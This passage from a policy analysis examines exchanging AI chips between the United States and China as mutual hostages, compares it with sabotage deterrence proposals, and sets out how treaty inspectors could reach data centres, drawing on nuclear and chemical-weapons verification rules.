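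A supplier that values the hostage it holds is tempted to provoke a cancellation so that it can keep the hostage. Williamson therefore advised a king who loves two daughters equally, and needs only to show good faith, to send the ugly one. AI chips are closer to the beautiful daughter, because the host state wants them about as much as the owner does and anyone with power and software can use them.

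In notes on the paper, a reader rejects the argument because a holder will do whatever benefits it at the time, regardless of earlier threats. This is less of a problem for compute. A government that lost its chips abroad would gain by taking the rival's, so its threat to retaliate is easy to believe. But a government would also be tempted to take the rival's chips unprovoked, and only concern for its own chips would hold it back.

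The sociologist Werner Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the condition in its simplest form. Suppose a person whom others trust gets R by honouring that trust and T by abusing it. Posting a hostage worth K to its giver makes the promise believable if

K > T − R

so the hostage must be worth more than the extra gain from cheating. Raub's basic model assumes that a cheater always loses the hostage and an honest party never does.

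### Swapping a fifth of each country's chips

Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China 14, close to their percentage shares of the world total in 2025. If each places 20 per cent with the other, 15 units go to China and 2.8 to the United States. If both governments then seize what they host, they have

United States: 75 − 15 + 2.8 = 62.8

China: 14 − 2.8 + 15 = 26.2

If the arrangement collapsed, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 5.4 to 2.4. China's stock would nearly double, so China would have a reason to make the arrangement collapse. The United States would have no such reason, since it would lose 15 units and gain at most 2.8.

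The threat of retaliation restrains China only if it could use very little of what it seized. If u is the usable share, Raub's condition becomes

2.8 > 15u, or u < 0.187

so China would have to find less than about 19 per cent of the seized compute usable. That is implausible for ordinary Nvidia chips, which Chinese companies already know how to use. Russia has flown Western airliners without official support for more than four years. Locks on the chips could lower the share, if they held. Schelling described partners in crime who depend on each other because one carries the gun and the other the ammunition, and a locked chip would divide the host and the owner in the same way.

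If China saw itself in a race, it might think seizure worthwhile even if it could use less than 19 per cent of the American chips. If it could use a tenth of them, it would end with 12.7 units, slightly fewer than it started with, but the United States would have about 60, and its lead would have shrunk to 4.7 to 1.

The American chips would also be dangerous by themselves. By Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's stock, 15 units is about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much compute as China has now. At half their top 16-bit speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 22 hours. China would keep the resulting model even if the United States seized the Chinese chips the next morning.

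### Swapping equal amounts

If each country instead places 10 units with the other, the swap exposes 13 per cent of the American stock and 71 per cent of China's. If each then seizes the other's chips and can use all of them, both end up where they started, with 75 units for the United States and 14 for China. If they can use less than that, both end up with fewer usable chips. Neither therefore gains in absolute terms as long as the other is sure to retaliate, though the balance between them can still shift a long way.

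| What each side places abroad | Share of seized chips that works | United States after both seize | China after both seize | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 75 | 14 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 20% of its stock | All | 62.8 | 26.2 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 20% of its stock | Half | 61.4 | 18.7 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 20% of its stock | None | 60 | 11.2 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 10 units | All | 75 | 14 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 10 units | Half | 70 | 9 | 7.8 to 1 |
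| 10 units | None | 65 | 4 | 16 to 1 |

A proportional swap tempts the weaker side to break the agreement, but swapping equal amounts may tempt the stronger side. An American government that thought it was in a race might accept losing 5 units to deprive China of 5. Beijing would foresee this, so it is hard to imagine China sending 71 per cent of its chips to the United States.

Negotiators could look for a swap that leaves the ratio unchanged after a mutual seizure. If the United States places x units and each host could use a share u of what it took, China would have to place

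y = x × (14 + 75u) ÷ (75 + 14u)

If half the seized chips would work, China would place 6.3 units for every 10 American ones. If the United States placed 10 units, China would therefore place 45 per cent of its stock. Nobody knows the working fraction, u, in advance. The United States would argue for a high figure and China for a low one, because China's contribution rises with u.

The two countries could start with a small swap. Schelling noted that parties can build trust by dividing a large exchange into many small ones. A first swap of 0.1 units each would put about 17,000 H100-equivalents in each country's territory, and either host would need more than four months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations on them.

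Cross-hosting would do less to stop a breakout at home. After an equal swap of 10 units, China would still have 4 units on its own territory, about 680,000 H100-equivalents, and could finish the same run in three or four days. The chips it had placed abroad would therefore deter a breakout only if Beijing valued them more than the forbidden model. A government that expected the model to decide a war would probably sacrifice any number of chips for it.

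### When retaliation is uncertain

So far the example has assumed that the victim of a seizure always retaliates. Let p be the chance that it does, and q the chance that it would have seized first anyway. A state that waits may lose its chips abroad, but it can then take the rival's, since it has nothing left to protect. In the 20 per cent swap, China does better by waiting if

15u × (1 − q) < 2.8 × (p − q)

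In the swap of 10 units, both numbers become 10. The table gives the largest usable share at which waiting still pays for China.

| Chance the US retaliates | Chance the US seizes first if China waits | 20% swap | 10-unit swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| 100% | 80% | 19% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 9% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 3% | 17% |

In a crisis, each side becomes more afraid that the other will move first. The second row shows that this fear gives neither side a reason to move first if retaliation is certain, because each can still seize the rival's chips later. Schelling worried that a country whose weapons could not survive a first strike would feel pressed to use them early. A state hosting a rival's cluster doesn't face this pressure, because the rival cannot disarm it by seizing chips somewhere else.

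If retaliation is doubtful, however, the same fear makes seizure much more attractive, as the last row shows. An American court, for example, might delay the seizure of a Chinese company's property, while an American company could expect little help from a court in Beijing. A government might also hold back to protect talks on another issue. A state planning to move first could erase its models abroad and let the licences on its chips lapse, leaving the victim little of value to seize.

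If war seemed certain, both governments would expect to lose their hosted chips anyway, so the threat of losing them would no longer restrain either side. Cross-border investments have failed to restrain governments before. German companies owned valuable businesses in the United States before the First World War, and the American government seized them after it entered the war, auctioning the drugmaker Bayer's American business in 1918.

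### Spying on hosted sites

The host's intelligence service would have physical access to the rival's machines and could try to copy its models. Brookings warns that the ownership, location and workloads of overseas sites create security risks that companies overlook in ordinary commercial decisions. Its main concern is American sites in friendly or neutral countries, whereas under cross-hosting the host would be the adversary the owner most wants to keep out.

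The owner could run only work that it would not mind exposing, such as openly published models. The chips would keep most of their value as a hostage, because losing computing capacity would hurt the owner no matter what the chips were running. But the owner would have to keep its best work and its customers' private data on its other chips, so the arrangement would put it at some disadvantage from the first day.

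The host would also worry about foreign engineers and a network link that ran straight to its rival. But some spying might be reassuring, which is why, according to Schelling, the ancients exchanged spies. A host that could see what the site was computing would have some evidence that the rival was not using it for forbidden training.

### Export controls

American rules exist partly to keep advanced chips out of China, and a 20 per cent swap would roughly double the compute there. Congress would probably object even if American staff ran the site.

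The objection is weaker where Chinese companies can rent the same chips elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

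Renting lets China use chips that stay outside its custody. Cross-hosting would put chips in its custody, though it would not have the use of them. Washington can tighten the rules on rental, but it could not withdraw chips from a Chinese site that Beijing had closed off. If the worry is a breakout, Chinese custody is more dangerous than rental.

Export controls would also complicate China's side of the swap. American officials could confiscate any smuggled chips that came back, so China would prefer to send chips it had made itself. Chinese chips are weaker, and few American engineers know how to program them, so the United States would gain less by seizing them. That would make them a better hostage by Williamson's standard, but the United States would also get less compensation if China broke its promise.

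### Companies would bear the losses

Governments would decide whether to seize the chips, but companies own most of them. Raub's condition depends on how much the deciding party values the hostage, and a president may care less about Google's data centre than Google does. In Russia, companies recently suffered losses because of a dispute between states. In April 2023, after Western governments had frozen Russian assets, President Putin put the Russian businesses of two energy companies, Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper, under state management.

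Analysts at the Modern War Institute note that an attack on a data centre harms every organisation that depends on it for storage or AI. A seizure would likewise harm customers who had no other supplier, as well as the owners.

Governments could take on the risk by buying the hosted chips or guaranteeing their owners against loss. At the H100's 2025 price, a guarantee for the American side of the 20 per cent swap would cover about $80 billion of hardware. Voters and finance ministries would then feel the loss, which would make the chips more effective as hostages. A government could also compensate its companies with the chips it seized in retaliation, which Raub calls a hostage's compensating effect. In the 20 per cent swap, those chips would replace less than a fifth of what American companies had lost.

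### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A better-known proposal uses the same logic at a distance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises their argument that countries will respond with cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on the chips and power supply. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the regime would have each state limit its own AI development while threatening to sabotage the other's.

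Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), data centres are hostages in Schelling's modern sense, because they stay at home within the rival's reach. Cross-hosting would return to the older practice of handing hostages over. A government could then carry out its threat by sending police to a building on its own soil, without hacking or bombing a nuclear power, so the threat would be easier to carry out and more believable. But seizing chips hosted elsewhere would only punish the state behind a forbidden project, whereas sabotage can stop the project itself.

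Both threats share a practical problem, which is that it can be hard to tell when a rival has crossed the line. MIRI notes that each state in the MAIM regime has to deter its rival and also accept the rival's limits, and that the proposal leaves the red line undefined. If a host's police enter a foreign-owned data centre, everyone can see that the host has broken its promise. A forbidden training run at home is much harder to see, and a state that seized its rival's compute by mistake would wreck the agreement.

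### How long destroying compute would delay a rival

A quantitative model posted on an online forum estimates how long physical attacks on compute would delay superintelligence. It sets the amount of effective compute needed for superintelligence, counting better algorithms as extra chips. It then forecasts each country's compute, with China holding 9 per cent of the world's total by the time of the attack, and subtracts the chips that the attacker destroys. It assumes that the defender keeps building on its original schedule whatever the attacks cost.

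| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of a country's present compute | Very little delay, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones |
| Destroy the leading chip factories instead | Peak delay almost ten times as long, but much shorter if the attack comes after the defender has installed most of the chips it needs |
| Destroy both | A similar peak, but the attack stays effective for longer |
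| Destroy both, then 90% of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

In the scenarios, attacks in the final year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years. The author roughly estimates that attacks in general would cause a delay of one to five years. Even that delay would require hitting several dozen sites, probably in a country with nuclear weapons.

The defender can also make better use of the compute that survives. In the model, a government can give nine-tenths of it to its leading developer and use all of that share for research, instead of using some to serve customers as the developer did before. This nearly offsets the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading developer may have more compute for research than it would have had without the attack.

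These results depend heavily on forecasts of growth in chips and algorithms, and on the assumption that the defender will pay any price to keep going, which might fail if investors refused to fund buildings that an enemy had begun to bomb. But the model's main conclusion applies even more strongly to cross-hosting, because a swap puts a smaller share of compute at risk. If new chips kept arriving fast enough to multiply a country's stock 3.3-fold in a year, the country would replace the loss of a fifth of its stock in about eight weeks. China would need five or six months to replace 71 per cent. The threat of losing hosted compute is therefore a weak deterrent while the chip supply is growing quickly. It would be much stronger under a treaty that froze the supply, since the loss would then be permanent.

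### Whether the threats would last

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether states could keep sabotaging each other, because each attack reveals a method that the victim can then block. Holding a rival's compute hostage is even more limited, since the host government can seize it only once. The paper also questions whether leaders would go through with attacks on data centres, given that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. That doubt applies less to cross-hosting, which requires a leader to act only at home.

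In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He thinks China could stay competitive by stealing models, and that countries could probably protect their nuclear forces even if a rival led in AI. If he is right, a government that fell behind would have less reason to sabotage a rival or to risk its hosted chips by breaking an agreement.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more hopeful that mutual threats would slow both sides down. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would have only missiles left to threaten, and a missile strike on a data centre could lead to nuclear war. Seizing hosted chips would give governments an option between a cyberattack and a missile strike. The paper also expects better algorithms and training spread over many sites to eventually make large data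 centres unnecessary. Rivals would then find each other's projects harder to sabotage, and the clusters they had exchanged would be worth less as hostages.

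## How inspectors get in under each arrangement

Whoever hosts declared chips, other governments need to detect a forbidden training run in time to act on it. Until monitoring built into the chips is reliable, that requires sending in inspectors, which depends on governments granting them access. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to start with continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, while most of the other methods they studied need years of research.

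An inspector needs a legal right to visit the site, approval as a named individual, a visa and a way to travel there. Someone at the site then has to open the gate within a fixed time and let in the necessary equipment. Afterwards the inspector needs immunity, so that no court can punish them for an honest inspection. A government that dislikes an inspection can obstruct any of these steps.

### The nuclear and chemical rules

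The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its basic agreements date from the 1970s, and a stricter Additional Protocol followed in 1997. The protocol was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

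The Chemical Weapons Convention, also in force since 1997, adds the challenge inspection. Any member can demand that another member be inspected, and that member has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The table compares the two systems. The chemical time limits come from *General Rules of Verification* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

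| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Right to visit | Declared nuclear sites, and some other places under the Additional Protocol | Any place in a member's territory or under its control |
| Objecting to an inspector | Three months to reject a name under the Protocol; the state can withdraw approval later | 30 days to reject a name; a later objection takes 30 days to work and cannot affect an inspection already announced |
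| Visa | Within a month, valid for at least a year | Within 30 days, valid for at least two years |
| Notice | A week or 24 hours for most routine visits; 24 hours under the Protocol, or two hours for another building on a site under inspection | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country |
| Travel to the site | No fixed limit | 24 hours after arrival for a declared facility, 36 hours for other places |
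| Entry | In working hours, unless the state agrees otherwise | After a briefing of up to three hours at most declared facilities; within 108 hours of arrival elsewhere |
| Equipment | Seals and instruments of agreed kinds | Anything on a list that members have approved; the state may check it on arrival |
| Immunity | Enough for inspectors to do their work | Like a diplomat's during the visit, and lasting for official acts |

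The 108 hours consist of 36 for travel and 72 for negotiating the site's boundary. If the two sides cannot agree, the inspected state's version stands, but that state must still provide access within the area the accuser named.

Both systems provide for "managed access", which lets the state protect secrets that have nothing to do with the inspection. Under the chemical rules, the state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and admit only some of the inspectors to certain rooms. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items are not used for anything prohibited. Copying this list into a compute agreement would be a mistake, because the computers in a data centre are nearly everything the inspectors would come to see. The agreement would have to list what the operator may never hide.

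The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for the United States and China than the Additional Protocol, because it binds them as fully as any other member. The Additional Protocol lets them, as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, choose which measures to accept. A compute agreement modelled on the convention would therefore require the two governments to give more access than they have ever given nuclear inspectors.

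### How governments keep inspectors out

By July 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, the inspectorate for chemical weapons. The convention encourages members to consult each other first, and they have also preferred to ask the OPCW for improvised missions, such as those in Syria and Britain. The strongest right of access in any global arms treaty is therefore untested. It may fail in the United States, where the implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds, although the convention does not.

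Many states have also left the practical arrangements for inspections incomplete. Members must give inspectors two-year visas, but the OPCW found that only 75 per cent did so, had promised to, or required no visa. Another 15 per cent issued visas for a year or less, and the rest had sent no usable answer. Fifty-one states had not named an airport or border crossing where a team could arrive, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Most of these states probably just neglected the paperwork, but in an emergency a team might spend its first day solving problems that the treaty was supposed to have settled.

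Nuclear inspectors have met more deliberate obstruction. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country. The rules let a state do this without giving a reason. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to its board, but the agreement sets no deadline for the board to act. The agency can also ask for a special inspection of a place that routine inspections don't cover, but it needs the state's agreement to enter. When it asked North Korea for one in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

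A government can also stop inspections by not paying for them. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing, mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution. She had already told staff that operations would pause in December (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). If the largest contributor to a compute inspectorate also had the most chips, it could weaken inspections of its own sites by withholding money, without denying inspectors visas.

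### What a cluster can do before inspectors enter

If inspectors gave only the minimum notice, a state that used every hour the rules allow could keep them out of a declared chemical plant for 39 hours (12 of notice, 24 of travel and 3 of briefing). It could keep them out of an undeclared place for 120 hours. The table shows how much a cluster of 100,000 H100s could compute in these periods at half its top 16-bit speed.

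| Time from notice to entry | Operations the cluster could perform |
|---|---|
| 2 hours (nuclear inspectors already on the site) | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| 24 hours (other nuclear visits under the Protocol) | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 39 hours (declared chemical plant) | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 120 hours (undeclared place) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

Only the two-hour rule would get inspectors inside before the cluster passed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take this cluster about 23 days, so even with a five-day delay inspectors would get in before it finished, provided someone raised the alarm in the first two weeks.

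The delay also gives a cheating state time to stop the job, delete the logs and send the half-trained model elsewhere. The chemical rules address a similar risk by requiring the inspected state to record every vehicle that leaves the site, starting no later than 12 hours after the team arrives in the country. Inspectors may then check outgoing vehicles, apart from private cars. These measures would make it hard to remove racks of chips by lorry. But a one-terabyte model can be sent over a cable in minutes, so a compute agreement would need a similar record of the site's network traffic, starting when the state receives notice.

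### When two governments control one site

A treaty that bars the host's police from a site can bar inspectors too. Luxembourg could not lawfully take an inspection team into the data embassy Estonia keeps there without Estonia's approval. If Luxembourg had also promised other countries that inspectors could visit every data centre on its territory, it would have to break one of the two promises whenever Estonia refused.

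The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with part of this problem. A challenge inspection can reach any place under a member's "jurisdiction or control" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention*), so a member cannot avoid inspection by building abroad. When one member has a facility in another's territory, the state that owns the facility has the duties of the inspected state, and the host must help the team reach it. The inspectorate notifies both states at the same time.

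Both states must also have approved every inspector. If each rejects 20 people from a list of 100, with no overlap, only 60 can go. At an American-run site in a country close to China, the United States might reject the Chinese inspectors and the host country might reject the American ones.

The convention is much weaker when the state in control of the site has not joined. The host must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in, but if it fails, it only has to show that it took those measures. Under a similar rule for compute, a host whose tenant had not joined could comply with the treaty by showing that it had asked for access, even if inspectors never got in.

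Even when both states have joined a treaty, they may not want to use its challenge inspection procedure. Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention at Guantánamo Bay, but it has never asked for a challenge inspection there.

### Who can refuse at each kind of site

| Arrangement | Who must accept inspection | Who can refuse an inspector or a visa | Who can open the gate |
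|---|---|---|---|
| National facility | The host | The host | The operator, on the host's orders |
| Foreign-operated site | The host, and in practice the operator's home state | The host | The operator, or the host's police by force |
| Data embassy | The host and the guest state | Both | The guest state |
| Leased base | The host and the state in control | Both | The controlling state's guards |
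| Sovereign base | The state in control | The state in control, and its neighbour if the team crosses the neighbour's land | The controlling state's guards |
| International site | The organisation and the host | The host | The organisation |
| Cross-hosting | Both rivals | Both | The owner's staff, or the host's police by force |

At a national facility one government handles every step, so it is easy to assign blame for a delay. But that government would benefit from a breakout, and it issues the inspectors' visas, provides their escorts and commands the operator. It might also seek a military exception. Under the nuclear rules, a state can withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor, if it tells the inspection agency and arranges terms. A similar clause for compute would let a government move chips into a closed military cluster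 after filing a notice.

At a site like the Abu Dhabi campus, the Emirati state could order a company to admit inspectors and could send police if it refused. But an American operator might break American law by showing a Chinese inspector around, because American export rules can treat a foreigner's inspection of equipment as an export if it reveals controlled technology. The United States would need to exempt inspections in advance, even though it has no authority over who enters the site.

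Access to a data embassy is more awkward because the host state controls the airport and the road while the guest state controls the building. Either can stop an inspection and blame the other. A leased base has the same weakness if inspectors must cross the host's land. The United States could fly inspectors straight to Guantánamo Bay, so Cuban obstruction would matter little, but Cuba couldn't get them into the base if the United States refused. Inspectors going to Akrotiri would probably land at a civilian airport in the Republic of Cyprus, so they would need the republic's permission to enter the country and Britain's to visit the base.

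Inspectors can get into an international site more easily, because the organisation's own staff already work inside and its members can write inspection into its founding treaty. Inviolable premises can be open to outside inspectors, as at ITER, which French labour inspectors may visit. The host country could still delay or block inspectors by withholding visas, as the United States has done to some UN delegates. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which is not yet in force, would require visas for inspectors within 48 hours of an application. Even that is slow if a cluster can pass a forbidden threshold in six hours.

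Under cross-hosting, each rival would depend on the other for visas and would have its own staff at the gate abroad. Each could also respond to a refusal by closing its own territory to inspectors. This gives both governments a stronger reason to cooperate than a neutral host has, at least while relations are normal. In a crisis, one refusal could close the sites in both countries to inspectors within a day.

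### Resident and visiting inspectors

Inspectors who live at a site have already passed most of these steps: they have their visas, their equipment is in place, and nobody has to warn the operator that they are coming. Rivals have accepted this before. From 1988 to 2001, under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors at a time could live outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet, later Russian, inspectors outside a plant at Magna in Utah. They could count missiles by monitoring what left through the gates, but inspectors at a data centre would need to go inside.

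Sending inspectors on visits costs less than stationing them on site, but they see less of what happens there. The basic nuclear safeguards agreements cap routine inspection at 50 days of one inspector's time a year for each reactor in a country. For any other plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap is at least 450 days. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all hours takes 2,190 eight-hour shifts a year, more than 40 times the reactor allowance.

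The cost depends mostly on the number of sites. One post needs about five people to cover nights, weekends and leave, so two posts need about ten people per site. The table uses Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's stock of AI compute, 17.1 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that each inspector costs €200,000 a year and that every site is the same size.

| Chips at each site (H100-equivalents) | Number of sites | Resident inspectors | Yearly cost |
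|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17,100 | 171,000 | €34 billion |
| 10,000 | 1,710 | 17,100 | €3.4 billion |
| 100,000 | 171 | 1,710 | €340 million |
| 1 million | 17 | 170 | €34 million |

If each site held 100,000 chips, resident inspectors would cost about four times the OPCW's budget, which is affordable for a treaty of this importance. Ten inspectors, enough to keep two on duty, would cost €2 million a year at a site whose chips sold for about $3 billion. Two on duty are probably too few for a site with a million chips in several buildings, but even ten on duty would cost only €170 million a year across all 17 sites of that size. With 1,000 chips per site, resident inspectors would be completely impractical. Consolidating chips into fewer sites also leaves fewer governments to persuade, as Scher and Thiergart point out, although every foreign-run site adds another government.

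The inspectorate could start with the largest sites while it recruits. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies commentary on a version of the MIRI draft describes a schedule in which states would declare sites above 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. It warns that a slower start gives states more chances to hide chips. At small sites, inspectors would have to rely on visits, some of them unannounced, as nuclear rules already allow for routine inspections.

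A levy on chips would protect the inspectorate's funding if a large contributor stopped paying. Raising €340 million a year from the world's stock would take about €20 per H100-equivalent, which operators could pay directly. The nuclear rules offer a partial precedent, because a state that accepts inspections without joining the agency must repay the full cost of those inspections.

Resident inspectors who spend years beside the same engineers may become too friendly with them, or too dependent on the host for housing and schools. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which reduces that risk. But the OPCW says the limit also makes it hard to keep experienced people, and in 2024 its members agreed to let it rehire former inspectors. Resident inspectors are also easier to expel. Under the nuclear rules a state could withdraw its approval of all of them at once, whereas the chemical rules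 would give the inspectorate 30 days to find replacements.

### Three clauses for a foreign-run site

In plain words, an agreement for a site that one state runs on another's territory would need to include the following.

1. The host and the state that controls the site both consent to inspection now, for as long as declared chips remain there. No rule that closes the site to officials, police or courts applies to the inspectors. Neither state may place declared chips under the control of a government that has not given the same consent.
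2. Both states approve one list of inspectors in advance. Each has 30 days to object and may reject no more than a fifth of the names. Both then issue visas valid for two years to everyone left. Inspectors who live at the site may enter any hall within two hours of asking, and visiting inspectors within 24 hours of giving notice, with equipment from an agreed list. Neither state may arrest them, or prosecute them later for their official work.
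3. If the inspectors are not inside on time, the chips stop until they are, whichever state is to blame. An arbitrator decides afterwards who caused the delay, and that state pays the other's losses.

The consent clause would settle the conflict in the Luxembourg agreement, because Estonia's approval would no longer depend on the timing of an inspection or the accusation behind it. It would also close the loophole for hosts whose tenants have not joined. The United States would probably resist it at existing bases, so negotiators might have to apply it only to sites that hold declared chips.

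The immunity in the second clause would worry the owners of valuable models. Under the chemical rules, nobody may search an inspector's papers, so a dishonest inspector might leave with stolen files on a drive. Immunity after the visit covers only official acts, not theft, but by then the inspector may be in a country that will not extradite. A safer rule would keep all equipment at the site under seal and let the operator supply blank notebooks.

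The third clause matters most where each government can blame the other. Without it, the cluster could run for weeks while a host that delays visas and an owner that locks the door argue over who is at fault. The clause makes both lose something from the first hour. If the owner refused to stop the chips, the host could cut the power without entering the building or breaching its inviolability. A malicious host could delay the inspectors to halt a rival's work, but it could already halt that work by cutting the power, and under the clause it would have to pay. The clause fails if the two governments are cheating together, or if the site has its own power plant, as the American base at Guantánamo does.
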